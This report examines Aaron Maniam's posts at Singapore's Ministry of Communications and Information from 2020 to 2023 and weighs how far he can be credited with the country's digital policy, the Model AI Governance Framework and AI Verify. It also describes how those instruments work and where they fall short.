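# Aaron Maniam's role in Singapore's digital and AI policy at the Ministry of Communications and Information, 2020–2023

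## His posts at the ministry and what they covered

Aaron Maniam is a Singaporean former civil servant who was a Deputy Secretary at the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) from January 2020 until mid-2023. In Singapore, a Deputy Secretary is a senior career official who runs a group of policy areas and ranks below the Permanent Secretary, the head of the ministry's staff. Maniam's areas included the digital economy, people's digital access and skills, digital diplomacy and, for at least part of the time, digital regulation.

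An agency and a regulator under the ministry produced Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and AI Verify. Official biographies credit other people with this work, and Maniam has no known public statement on either. His part in AI policy is easy to overstate, mostly because the dates fit his time at the ministry so well, but also because he now works as an academic on how governments use technology, including AI. The framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI, first appeared in January 2019, and a revised edition followed in January 2020, the month he arrived. AI Verify, a toolkit for companies to test their own AI systems, came out in May 2022. The AI Verify Foundation, which develops the toolkit as open-source software, dates from June 2023, about when he left.

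He came to the ministry as a generalist. Internet Governance Forum's *Aaron Maniam*, a biography from March 2022, has the fullest account of his early career. He joined the government in 2004 and spent two years on the foreign service's North America desk. He then spent two years at the embassy in Washington, where he coordinated liaison with Congress and handled Middle East issues. His next job was scenario planning in the Public Service Division, which manages the civil service, and in January 2010 he became the first head of the Centre for Strategic Futures, the government's new foresight unit. From July 2011 he ran an institute at the Civil Service College that trains public-sector leaders. After a year at Oxford for a master's degree in public policy, he moved to the Ministry of Trade and Industry, where from 2014 to 2017 he coordinated economic policy and regulated the manufacturing,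 services and tourism sectors. None of these jobs was in technology, though at the trade ministry he was also in charge of long-term economic transformation.

That biography skips from 2017 to 2020. According to the National University of Singapore's *Aaron Shahril Yusoff Maniam*, he left the trade ministry in September 2017 and began a doctorate at Oxford the next month. His thesis compared leading digital states such as Estonia, New Zealand and Singapore, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. So he had studied how governments digitise for two years before he took up a digital portfolio, and he finished the doctorate in June 2022, well into the job. The National University of Singapore page lists him in the foreign and administrative services continuously from 2004 to 2023, which suggests that he stayed in government service while he studied, but it lists no government post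 between 2017 and 2020.

Sources differ slightly on when he left MCI. The university gives May 2023, while Civil Service College's *Aaron Maniam* gives June. The difference matters mainly because the AI Verify Foundation started in June, and he may already have left by then.

### Who decides what in Singapore's digital policy

The minister answers to Parliament for the ministry's policy. S. Iswaran held the post when Maniam joined. Josephine Teo succeeded him on 15 May 2021 and, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *Mrs Josephine Teo*, took charge of Smart Nation and Cybersecurity on the same day. Politicians also present the policy in public. In the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Building a Vibrant and Secure Digital Future, Together*, Rahayu Mahzam, a junior political office-holder, makes the case for digital access and literacy, although officials' biographies place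 that subject in Maniam's portfolio.

The Permanent Secretary ranks below the minister. Yong Ying-I held that post until 1 April 2022, followed by Joseph Leong, as the Public Service Division announced in *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2022). In its tribute to Yong on her retirement, the Division credited her leadership with strengthening digital regulation, engagement and diplomacy. All of this overlaps with duties that Maniam held at various times. Both officials can be credited with the same work because they held different ranks in the same hierarchy, but the overlap is a reason for care with claims that something was done "under his leadership".

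Much of the detailed work happens outside the ministry's own offices. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an agency under the ministry, develops and regulates the technology and media sectors. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) enforces the data protection law. Lew Chuen Hong became head of both on 20 June 2020, according to PDPC's *New Commissioner for Personal Data Protection Commission* (2020).

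IMDA and the PDPC also share senior staff at the next level down. Yeong Zee Kin was both an Assistant Chief Executive of IMDA and Deputy Commissioner of the PDPC, and according to a Singapore Academy of Law biography (2025), he "spearheaded" the Model AI Governance Framework. By December 2023 Denise Wong held the same two posts, and Singapore Conference on AI's *Denise Wong* (2023) lists AI governance policy among her duties. An identifiable official at IMDA was therefore responsible for AI governance. None of Maniam's biographies places IMDA or the PDPC under him.

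Even so, officials moved between the ministry and IMDA or worked for both. Tan Kiat How, who ran IMDA until June 2020, had earlier been a Deputy Secretary at the ministry. A *Guest of Honour* biography from Singapore International Cyber Week, the country's annual cybersecurity conference, credits Tan with championing the ethical use of AI but doesn't make clear in which job. Gwenda Fong, who later became a Deputy Secretary, worked for both bodies from April 2022, as a planning chief at IMDA and a director for futures research at MCI. A Deputy Secretary could well have had a say in IMDA's AI work through links of this kind, but no published source shows that Maniam did.

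Technology for the government's own use came under the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group, a separate body in the Prime Minister's Office that developed digital services for citizens and businesses. According to *Ng Chee Khern*, a profile from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, the group had its own Permanent Secretary, Ng, from May 2017 to March 2022. The group and MCI came to share leaders while Maniam was at the ministry. Teo was the minister for both from May 2021, and Leong was Permanent Secretary of both from April 2022. But the ministry acquired a Deputy Secretary for digital government only after Maniam had left. The post appears in the 2025 *Senior Management* list of the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, as MCI has been called since 8 July 2024. The starting assumption should be that the use of AI by Singapore's own agencies between 2020 and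 2023 lay outside his job.

### From "Information" to "International"

Maniam had two titles at MCI, and his published duties differed between them. The earlier title was Deputy Secretary (Industry and Information). The OECD's biography of him for an event it held in 2020 describes him as overseeing "digital economics, digital regulation, digital literacy and access, and public sector broadcasting".

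By March 2022 he was Deputy Secretary (Industry & International). His Internet Governance Forum biography from that month lists his work at MCI as the digital economy, digital literacy and digital diplomacy. Regulation and broadcasting no longer appear. By then he was also chief of the Global Positioning Strategy Office, which coordinated government agencies' work on public diplomacy, soft power and national branding. These changes suggest that his work had become more international.

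The exact date of the change is unclear. The best evidence from between the two biographies dates from 6 September 2021. It is the Public Service Division's profile *We're Learning How to Roll with the Punches and Be More Agile*, which calls him simply "Deputy Secretary". It describes his work as covering rules on disinformation, competition, data security and privacy, as well as data agreements and the digital chapters of trade agreements. If that accurately describes his own duties, he was still responsible for regulation in September 2021 and gave it up in the following six months. But it may equally be a loose description of the whole ministry's work. Short biographies also leave things out, so the absence of regulation from the March 2022 biography is good evidence, but not proof, that he was no longer responsible for it.

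Later CVs omit the change and the fact that digital regulation was once among his duties. The National University of Singapore lists his title as "Industry & International" for the whole period from January 2020, and the Blavatnik School of Government describes his MCI work without mentioning regulation. He kept the "Industry & International" title until the end of his time at the ministry, or close to it, since the *Speaker Bio* for a 2023 event of the International Development Law Organization still uses it.

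The ministry used "digital readiness" to mean people having the access, skills and confidence to use digital technology. The subject was clearly in Maniam's portfolio under both titles, but no known biography puts the phrase in his title. It was in Fong's title at IMDA, where she was responsible for developing and running digital readiness programmes from April 2022, according to a Singapore International Cyber Week *Speaker* biography.

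### Who held digital regulation afterwards

Fong became a Deputy Secretary at MCI on 1 January 2023. Her moderator biography for Singapore International Cyber Week lists her duties as digital infrastructure, "regulation of the digital ecosystem", strategic planning and corporate development. The same page gives her title as both "Development and Regulation" and "Development and Resilience", so the title alone doesn't establish what she covered. A colleague of the same rank was therefore responsible for digital regulation during Maniam's last five or six months at the ministry. Who was responsible for it just before her, from September 2021 at the earliest to the end of 2022, is unknown. AI Verify was released in the middle of that period.

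The case for linking him to the AI instruments through his regulatory duties is therefore weak. He had been at the ministry for a few weeks at most when the revised Model AI Governance Framework appeared in January 2020, too short a time to have shaped it from that post. By the time AI Verify appeared in May 2022, his published duties no longer included digital regulation.

AI governance may have been part of Maniam's portfolio even after regulation had left it, because neither instrument is regulation in the ordinary sense. The framework is voluntary, and companies run AI Verify on themselves. MCI might have treated both as part of developing the digital economy, which Maniam was responsible for throughout, or as part of digital diplomacy, which was among his duties by 2022. AI doesn't appear in any of his published duties, so they don't show whether he was responsible for AI governance.

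Poon Hong Yuen, previously a Deputy Secretary at the Ministry of Manpower, most likely succeeded Maniam directly in the "Industry & International" post. A second Singapore International Cyber Week *Moderator* biography lists Poon with exactly Maniam's title but gives no starting date. The post had been renamed by April 2024, when the Singapore Government Directory's *Ministry of Communications and Information* entry listed Poon as Deputy Secretary (Digital Economy and International) and Fong as Deputy Secretary (Digital Society and Development). Poon must therefore have held the older title at some point in the ten or eleven months after Maniam left, which leaves little time for anyone to have served between them. A dated announcement would be needed to confirm the direct succession.

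AI appeared in the ministry's structure only later. The same directory entry lists a National AI Group among the ministry's divisions. By November 2026, MDDI's senior management included Pao Jia Yu as Deputy Secretary (Development & Artificial Intelligence) and He Ruimin as Government Chief AI Officer. Neither of Maniam's titles mentioned AI, and the later posts are not evidence that his covered it.

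### Four strengths of evidence

The evidence about what Maniam did as an official falls into four kinds, which vary a good deal in quality.

- He describes doing the work. In the 2021 profile, for instance, he told the Public Service Division that he and his colleagues were thinking about how digitalisation could form part of foreign policy. Even here "we" may mean his own team or the whole ministry, and an official speaking on a government website is unlikely to dwell on what went badly.
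- An official source names him as responsible for a particular piece of work. Yeong's credit for the Model AI Governance Framework is a good example of what this looks like. Such biographies tend to flatter, but they do commit an institution to a claim about a person.
- The work fell within his portfolio at the time, according to a dated biography. This supports the statement that he oversaw a policy area. It can't show that he started, designed or even much influenced a given policy within it, and for digital regulation it depends heavily on the year.
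- The ministry or one of its agencies did the work while he was there, and no document connects him with it. The overlap in dates is then the only evidence, and it would serve just as well for every other senior official at MCI.

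## 2020–2023: digital economy, access and diplomacy, as he explained them

Maniam's four known public statements from his time at MCI are an interview from 2020, two articles that a civil service magazine published on the same day in September 2021, and an undated interview about outsourcing. They cover the pandemic, small firms, access to technology and the skills that civil servants lack. He didn't discuss AI in any of them, though he briefly mentioned a bot for a government website as an example.

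### Governing through the pandemic

The earliest piece is GovInsider's *How can Singapore steer through volatility?*, which is undated but clearly comes from the first year of Covid-19. Maniam expected people to live with the virus rather than get past it, and thought many "assumptions of physicality" would no longer hold. Remote work, for instance, made it harder to say whether being employed in a country means living there or paying taxes there from elsewhere. He expected government offices to become hybrid, because mentoring and brainstorming still needed people in a room.

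He also said that the virus had deepened existing inequalities in every society. Working from home, he explained, suited people with comfortable homes, but others lacked a good connection, space or a safe place to be. He argued that "communities and governments have a duty to step in". A year later, concern about inequality was half of his stated priority at the ministry.

Much of the interview was about foresight, his earlier specialism, and how to get leaders to take uncertain futures seriously. In one exercise, leaders wrote the front page of a newspaper dated ten years ahead. He was more cautious about digital government than the technology press tends to be. GovInsider asked about "government as a platform", the idea of rebuilding the state around shared online services, much like Netflix or Spotify. Maniam doubted that a platform would replace ministries, because its contents would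 still depend on their expertise. He cared more about people, mindsets and culture than about structure.

He had expressed a similar view before he joined MCI. In Salzburg Global Seminar's *Responsible Innovation and Reaching a Dynamic Balance*, from a 2019 retreat, he explained that Singapore gave its agencies broad guidelines and let them make their own digital plans. So this was probably his own view and not just his new ministry's position.

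### The dividend and the divide

In September 2021, Maniam told Challenge, the Public Service Division's magazine, that his team's top priority was "maximising the dividend and minimising the divide from the adoption of technology". The dividend is the economic and social value that people and firms get from digital tools. The divide is the gap between people who have the access and skills to use those tools and those who don't, often because of age, disability or another disadvantage.

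The article describes three examples of work that it says his team did with other agencies. SME Go Digital gave small and medium-sized enterprises financial support and access to expertise to digitise part of their business. Another programme gave firms mentors with the skills of a chief technology officer, presumably because few small firms could afford to employ one full-time. The third provided computers and internet access to families in need.

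These descriptions are in the magazine's words and don't include budgets, subsidy rates or numbers of firms and families. They are decent evidence that Maniam's team was involved in the programmes, but not of how well the programmes worked. Singapore told a 2022 conference of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that more than 100 partners had pledged support for affordable connections, devices and digital skills, but that figure doesn't measure how many people got online.

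The two aims overlap. In a statement at the UN in October 2022, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) listed very small firms alongside elderly people and children from poorer homes as groups that digital inclusion must reach. A grant that helps a tiny shop take orders online therefore serves both aims. But they can conflict, because firms and households that already have the skills often benefit soonest from new technology. Maniam didn't explain how his team chose between the aims when they conflicted.

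He said more about how the ministry worked. It had to set up access programmes at short notice during the pandemic, he said, and its leaders would try an idea without always requiring a lot of research first. He gave the example of S. Iswaran, then the minister, who suggested holding a public dialogue on the voice app Clubhouse within a couple of weeks of the app becoming popular.

His most specific claim about a result is in the companion article, Singapore's Public Service Division's *Everything We Do is Designing an Experience of Some Kind* (2021). He recalled conversations with a friend who campaigns on disability, which proved useful because MCI was thinking about accessible communications. Televised broadcasts of major speeches now had sign language interpretation, and he put this down partly to officials' having been curious enough to ask people what they needed. Even here he said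 "we". (A caption in the article still gives his older title, "Industry and Information", so the change to "International" probably came after September 2021.)

### In-skilling

In the same article Maniam urged public officers to "in-skill, not just out-source". In-skilling is his own word for building any kind of capability inside government. He explained the idea at length in Governance Matters' *In-skilling Our Way to a Digital Government*, an interview from his time at MCI. The only known copy of the interview is an undated repost.

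Maniam began by comparing technology with education and health care, where governments train teachers and employ doctors and nurses instead of leaving everything to private firms. He said governments are quicker to give up on technology because they can't match the expertise of a Google or a Facebook, and he called this "a big mistake". Officials who don't understand the technology may not know what they are asking for, which tempts vendors to take advantage of them. The officials then struggle to monitor the vendors' work.

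His evidence came from his doctoral research on Singapore, New Zealand and Estonia. He named two projects that had gone wrong, one at Estonia's social sector payments agency and one to digitise New Zealand's education payroll. In both cases, he said, the government had left its vendors to do most of the work on their own.

The remedy starts before anyone signs a contract, when officials should ask whether the project is suitable for outsourcing, whether it is mission critical and how specific it is to their agency. They should also define success and decide how to measure it. Maniam didn't want governments to build everything themselves. A website bot needs no skills specific to government, so an agency can reasonably buy one. By the same reasoning, an agency should be much warier of outsourcing a critical system that nobody else uses.

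He found that all three governments had concentrated on the same skills:

- technical skill, meaning coders, programmers and engineers;
- digital leadership, from people who may not know the technology deeply but can connect its current and future forms;
- contract management by people who understand technology. The specifications for a chair or a laptop are clear from the start, but those for a digital transformation keep shifting.

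He thought a team of five or ten such people might be enough. He warned in Challenge that simply hiring more technical staff would bloat the civil service, and he wanted other officers to learn enough to be "literate consumers" of technology.

The three governments acquired these skills differently. Singapore used scholarships and on-the-job training, and spread technical knowledge across its public service. New Zealand, an early adopter of New Public Management, which brings private-sector methods into government, made long-term hires from business. Estonia could redirect engineering talent that was partly a legacy of Soviet space and scientific research. Maniam therefore advised countries to start from their own administrative culture, then look for skills they already had, perhaps in scientific agencies or the military, and only then fill the gaps.

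Governments with little money could use outsourcing to train their own staff by putting them on the vendor's project. He had done something similar when building up foresight work in Singapore. For every person he lent to another agency's project, he made the agency supply two, so that it would not keep relying on his team.

Three countries are too few to support all of these conclusions. All three are leading digital states, so comparing them can't show whether in-skilling works where the civil service is weak, although Maniam extended his advice to developing countries. Each country also took its own route, so the merits of the route can't be separated from the country's other characteristics. No example supported the estimate of five or ten people.

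Cause and effect are uncertain too. An agency with few technical staff may also have an unrealistic deadline or muddled requirements, and either could cause a project to fail. The most informative cases would be well-staffed projects that failed and thinly staffed ones that succeeded, but Maniam mentioned neither. His research design was better than the number of countries suggests. According to the research organisation Para Limes, his thesis compared tax and social policy agencies, which allows contrasts within countries as well as between them. The New Zealand payroll seems to fall outside those agencies, though, so it may have been an illustration rather than one of his cases.

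Some of the best support for his argument comes from Singapore's own failures, which he left out. A serving official may well find it easier to discuss Estonia's failures than his own government's. Chan Cheow Hoe, the government's chief digital technology officer, described Singapore's bluntly in ZDNet's *Singapore reinstalling technical knowledge to keep vendors honest*. When Chan arrived from banking in 2014, the government had been outsourcing for almost two decades. Its projects typically took three to five years and cost tens of millions of Singapore dollars before they failed. Apolitical's *Inside Singapore's digital transformation* also traces a loss of internal skills to outsourcing from the 1990s onwards, and dates the change of course to about 2014 or 2015.

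Those dates also limit the credit Maniam can take. Singapore had begun to rebuild its technical staff about five years before he joined MCI, and another body was responsible for the government's own technology. That body's digital services team already had a method close to the one he recommended. In GovInsider's *Why does Singapore ‘co-source’ digital services?*, the team's director, Mark Lim, describes mixed teams of officials and vendors working in the same office. Maniam contributed a name and an international comparison to a change already well under way.

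### Digital economy agreements and their AI article

Digital diplomacy is the part of Maniam's portfolio most clearly connected to AI. Alongside the data agreements and digital trade chapters his team worked on, Singapore was signing a newer kind of treaty, the digital economy agreement. The law firm Allen & Gledhill (2021) defines this as an agreement that sets rules for digital trade between two or more economies and commits them to work together on digital projects.

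Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020, and it took effect for Singapore and New Zealand in January 2021. Its text, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, contains promises of very different strength. The parties may not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions and, with narrow exceptions, must accept electronic trade documents as the legal equivalent of paper. On data, they "affirm their level of commitments" to let businesses move information across borders and not to force them to use local servers, with exceptions allowed for public policy reasons. That wording suggests they were restating promises from other agreements.

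Some of this reached the small firms Maniam's team was trying to help. IMDA (2020) encouraged businesses to join SME Go Digital and a national e-invoicing network, and described both as aligned with DEPA. New Zealand and Singapore adopted the same invoicing standard, Peppol, which speeds up processing and payment for firms that trade between the two countries, according to slides in UN Mongolia's *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*.

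DEPA has a separate article on AI, Article 8.2. The parties "shall endeavour" to promote ethical and governance frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. When adopting these frameworks, they must also try to take account of internationally recognised principles such as explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values. Both obligations are hard to breach because they only require the parties to try. The article names no particular framework, so it doesn't oblige Chile or New Zealand to copy Singapore's, and voluntary guidance would seem to satisfy it. It would also do little about governments' own use of AI, because DEPA excludes services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority and nearly all government procurement.

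Maniam could hardly have shaped this article while at MCI. The timeline in the trade ministry's *The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement DEPA Overview* (2024) begins in May 2019 and shows that Singapore substantially concluded the negotiations on 21 January 2020, the month he arrived. Maniam does not appear in any known record of the talks. His ministry, however, led the effort together with the trade ministry and IMDA, with help from the central bank and others, according to the trade ministry's *Singapore Leads the Way in New Digital Economy*. Trade ministers represented Singapore in public. Chan Chun Sing signed the agreement, and his successor, Gan Kim Yong, attended the members' meeting in Paris in October 2021.

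He had more time to influence the agreements that followed. Singapore's agreement with Australia took effect in December 2020. Singapore opened talks with the United Kingdom in June 2021 and signed an agreement in February 2022. It concluded negotiations with South Korea in December 2021. The trade ministry's *Singapore and the Republic of Korea conclude negotiations* (2021) credits the same three bodies with leading the whole series.

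The Australian agreement came with a separate *MOU on Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, in which the two governments say they want to realise the benefits of AI, minimise its risks and shape international frameworks, policies and standards. OpenGov Asia reported that Iswaran, then both Maniam's minister and the minister in charge of trade relations, signed it for Singapore. AI diplomacy was therefore part of MCI's business, and Maniam could plausibly have worked on it as a Deputy Secretary for the digital economy, though nothing published shows that he did.

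Officials' work on such agreements often leaves little public record. During the British talks, the three Singaporean bodies and the British Chamber of Commerce in Singapore invited companies to a roundtable on what the agreement should do for them. They did not record it, and they held it under Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

Maniam's appearances abroad are almost as hard to trace. No transcript of his remarks has been found from the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum on internet policy, or from the International Development Law Organization's 2023 event. WSIS Forum's *High-Level Participants* (2023), the list for a UN-backed meeting on the information society, doesn't include him. When Singapore launched a digital branch of the Forum of Small States, an informal grouping it had founded in 1992, IMDA's chief executive, Lew Chuen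 Hong, was the speaker at the Geneva reception in October 2022.

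## The AI governance framework and AI Verify: what they are and who made them

Singapore's AI framework grew out of a discussion paper that PDPC, the data protection regulator, issued in June 2018, about a year and a half before Maniam joined the ministry. PDPC adapted the paper into the first edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) and released it at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 23 January 2019. In IMDA's *Transcript of Interview with Minister S Iswaran at the World Economic Forum* (2019), S. Iswaran, then the minister, explained that the framework was guidance and not law because AI was "too new and too nascent to have very firm rules".

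The second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* came out at the next Davos meeting, on 21 January 2020, and remained current throughout Maniam's time at the ministry.

### How the framework works

PDPC wrote the framework for organisations that use AI at scale, for example to process loan applications or run a ride-hailing app. It does not cover a company that merely updates office software that now includes AI. The government is also outside its scope and has its own internal guidelines, according to *AI Verify*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank.

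The framework has two guiding principles. Decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be "human-centric", which means putting people's well-being and safety first. PDPC concedes that nobody can achieve perfect explainability, transparency or fairness, and asks organisations to get as close as they can. Most of the document turns these principles into practices in four areas, with examples from companies:

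- Internal governance covers who is responsible for AI inside the company. Mastercard scores each proposed use for risk and refers the high-risk ones to a council that includes its data, privacy and security chiefs.
- The level of human involvement depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do.
- Operations covers the data and the model. The recruitment technology firm pymetrics checks its models against a US test for discrimination. If a model selects 50 out of 100 qualified men, it must select at least 40 out of 100 qualified women.
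- Communication with stakeholders includes telling people that they are dealing with AI and giving them a way to query its decisions. The drug company MSD tells employees that its IT helpdesk chatbot is AI-powered, and a person takes over after three unsatisfactory answers.

Companies supplied these accounts themselves, so they illustrate the advice better than they prove that it works.

The second edition added most of the company examples, along with advice on robustness, which is a model's ability to handle faulty or unexpected input. Its wording is also softer in places. In 2019 PDPC wrote that organisations "should include" some or all of a list of governance features, and a year later it wrote that organisations "may wish to consider" them.

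The second edition came out with a self-assessment guide, the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), which the Forum developed with IMDA and PDPC. The guide opens with questions on why the company wants to use AI at all, followed by questions on the four areas. One question is whether the company has assessed the harm its system might do to the people it affects. The steps suggested for this question include listing everyone affected and testing the system with groups of customers. The guide advises companies against adopting every practice and marks some questions as relevant only in limited scenarios. Companies answer the questions themselves and, since the scheme is voluntary, needn't show anyone the answers.

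### Working out how much human control a system needs

PDPC distinguishes three levels of human control. With a human "in the loop", the AI only recommends and a person makes each decision, as when a doctor considers a diagnosis that software has suggested. With a human "over the loop", the system runs by itself but a person supervises it and can take over. With a human "out of the loop", the system decides and nobody can override it.

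To choose between them, a company rates the severity and probability of harm from a wrong decision as high or low, which gives a grid of four boxes. PDPC works through the example of an online shop that wants AI to recommend food to customers based on their browsing and past purchases, with no staff involved.

The shop first defines the harm, which is recommending products that don't meet the customer's needs. The severity is low because customers still decide whether to buy. The probability depends on how good the system is, but the severity is low enough that the shop can leave humans out of the loop either way. It should then review that choice regularly, in case the risks or society's expectations change.

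The result depends heavily on how the shop defines harm. In the first edition, PDPC added that the system might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain customers, and that the shop should consider adjusting it because of diabetes concerns. The second edition leaves this out. If the shop had counted damage to health as a harm, "low severity" would have been much harder to justify.

The grid is least helpful in difficult cases. PDPC doesn't specify, for instance, whether a severe but unlikely harm calls for a person to approve every decision or only to supervise. It does advise that people be able to take control of safety-critical systems, or shut them down safely where control isn't possible. It also lists further considerations, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is practical.

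Grab, the Singaporean ride-hailing company, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, far too many for people to check, and a poor match between driver and passenger rarely endangers anyone. It therefore left humans out of the loop. Suade Labs, which makes software for financial regulation, kept a person in the loop because the software's output takes expertise to interpret and mistakes could be costly for its clients. The considerations did not conflict in either case, and the framework has no rule for a system that is both dangerous and too fast for people to check.

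### What AI Verify tests

IMDA and PDPC developed AI Verify to give companies that followed the framework some evidence to show outsiders, who until then had little to rely on except the companies' word. Josephine Teo, who had succeeded Iswaran as minister, announced the toolkit at Davos on 25 May 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum traces the idea partly to early 2020, when the European Commission set out plans to regulate AI and Singapore's regulator began to expect closer oversight.

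AI Verify consists of a testing framework, which lists principles and the evidence for each, and a software toolkit. An AI system's developer or owner runs the tests on its own computers, so the model and data stay inside the company. Teo (2022), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*, called it a resource for "voluntary self-assessment".

The testing framework has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth together with social and environmental well-being. The pilot version assessed only eight of them, according to *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. It did not yet check security, data governance or inclusive growth. By June 2023 the checks covered all 11, according to the press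 release reproduced in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023).

Most of the assessment consists of process checks, in which the company looks for documents showing that it has followed good practice. One check in the current version, described in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, is for an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, with the policy document itself as the evidence.

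Only three principles also have technical tests, which the toolkit runs on the model with established open-source software:

- For explainability, it estimates how much each input contributed to the model's output. In a bank's lending model, the test might show that income counted for more than age.
- For robustness, it checks whether the model still performs as expected when it receives unexpected input.
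- For fairness, the owner specifies sensitive attributes, such as sex, and the toolkit compares the model's output with the correct answers to look for bias. Fairness has several competing measures, so the software guides the user through choosing one.

The fairness test therefore depends on the owner's choices. If a bank doesn't list age as a sensitive attribute, a good result is no evidence that its model treats older applicants fairly.

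At the end, the toolkit produces a report for the company's developers, managers and business partners. It summarises the technical results and lists which of the documents exist. The list is useful, but a company can have a good policy that its staff ignore.

### The limits of a good report

The Ministry of Communications and Information's launch announcement, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), states that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and can't guarantee that a system is free from risk or bias.

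The toolkit also had no pass mark. Companies chose their own benchmarks and used the tests to show that they had met them, so a firm could get a favourable report by setting low ones. IMDA hoped to collect benchmarks for particular industries as more companies used the toolkit. It also expected that independent testers and certification bodies would eventually be needed, which suggests that it didn't intend self-testing to replace them.

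The pilot version also worked only on common models that learn from labelled examples to sort cases into categories or predict a number, mostly from tables or images. It couldn't test generative AI, which produces text, pictures and other content. This gap mattered much more once OpenAI released ChatGPT, six months after AI Verify came out. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023), a leaflet from June, still states that the toolkit can't test generative AI. AI Verify therefore couldn't test the technology behind most of the public debate about AI at any point during Maniam's time at the ministry.

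There is little public evidence on how well AI Verify worked for the systems it could test. Ten companies had tried it or commented on it before the launch, and more than 50 had shown interest in the pilot by June 2023, though that figure doesn't show how many used it. IMDA's *Quotes from Industry and Partners*, an annex to the launch announcement, contains statements from the early participants. For example, the technology services firm NCS describes trying an early version on a transport project in April 2022. All the statements are favourable, as one would expect at a launch, and none mentions a fault that the tests uncovered. *Governing AI* (2025), a later official account in the civil service's policy journal *Ethos*, is more modest and concedes that AI Verify is "by no means a perfect tool".

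IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation to get outside help with these gaps. It launched on 7 June 2023, according to Data Protection Report, and the toolkit's code became open source at the same time. Seven "premier" members decide the toolkit's direction. They were IMDA and six companies that develop AI themselves: Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, which belongs to the Singaporean state investor Temasek. More than 50 other organisations joined as general members.

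### Who gets the credit

PDPC published the framework, and IMDA and PDPC developed AI Verify. Singapore's data protection law designates IMDA as the PDPC. The most direct link between Maniam's ministry and AI Verify is the announcement of the toolkit, which the ministry issued jointly with IMDA and PDPC. But the announcement credits only IMDA and PDPC with developing the toolkit.

Both had help from the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, chaired by former attorney-general V. K. Rajah. Its 11 members included company leaders and advocates of consumer and social interests, according to IMDA (2020). PDPC also consulted other organisations, thanking 19 in the framework's first edition and 38 in the second, among them Apple, Google, Grab and several banks. Early users of AI Verify included Amazon's cloud business, Meta, Singapore Airlines and the Singaporean bank DBS.

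Ministers presented the work in public. Iswaran signed the forewords to both editions of the framework and announced the second in *Remarks by Minister S Iswaran at the Joint Press Conference*. Teo launched AI Verify and, a year later, the Foundation. Tan Kiat How, who then headed IMDA and PDPC, wrote a foreword to the self-assessment guide.

The programme for Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxAI 2022* (2022), an AI conference held a week after AI Verify's launch, lists two more IMDA officials. Yeong Zee Kin, whose biography credits him with spearheading the framework, moderated a session on trustworthy AI in practice. All four speakers came from companies that had tried AI Verify or commented on it. Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive in charge of IMDA's BizTech group, moderated a discussion of AI in 2030. That places her among IMDA's senior people on AI, though the programme doesn't specify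 what she did on the toolkit.

### Maniam and the dates

Maniam's name appears in none of these acknowledgements, forewords, announcements or conference listings, but this is weak evidence that he was not involved. The acknowledgements thank only organisations. The forewords and announcements name ministers, the head of an agency and business leaders, and such documents seldom mention officials of his rank.

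The conference programme is more informative because it names officials below the head of IMDA, and a Deputy Secretary closely involved in AI Verify could easily have been listed with them. But it is only one programme, and the ministry may have preferred to let IMDA present its own work.

| Instrument | Release date | Maniam's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, first edition | 23 January 2019 | Doctoral student at Oxford |
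| Framework, second edition, and self-assessment guide | 21 January 2020 | First month at the ministry |
| AI Verify | 25 May 2022 | Deputy Secretary (Industry & International) |
| AI Verify Foundation | 7 June 2023 | Last month at the ministry, or just after he left |

The first edition came out before Maniam joined the ministry, and the second was probably almost finished when he arrived, since its footnotes cite web pages that PDPC consulted in October and December 2019.

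PDPC later added a guide to redesigning jobs for AI. It wasn't among the documents Iswaran announced in January 2020, but it was out by the time of Teo's speech in June 2022. Maniam could have had a part in it, since he was responsible for the digital economy, a related subject, throughout that period, but no known document connects him with the guide.

If Maniam made a contribution that left no public record, it was most likely to AI Verify. Much of its development must have taken place while he was at the ministry, and some of it possibly before digital regulation left his portfolio. By the launch he was also responsible for digital diplomacy, and AI Verify had diplomatic aims. Singapore wanted foreign companies to join the pilot and hoped to use the results to influence international standards, while IMDA was working with the US Department of Commerce to make the two countries' AI frameworks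 compatible. Part of the project therefore arguably fell within his portfolio, but no official source names him as responsible for any of it.

The evidence linking Maniam to the Foundation is weaker, because only the dates connect them. IMDA must have been recruiting the Foundation's members during his last months in office, even if he left in May. By then, though, Gwenda Fong was the Deputy Secretary for digital regulation, and the launch announcement credits IMDA with setting up the Foundation.

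## After June 2023: later AI rules and his own later views

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation published the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI on 30 May 2024, about a year after Maniam left the ministry. IMDA had released a discussion paper on generative AI in June 2023, when it launched the Foundation, so officials must have started work on the subject during his last months in office. But they didn't release a draft framework until January 2024, and no known document connects him with the discussion paper or the framework.

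### Guidance for generative AI and agents

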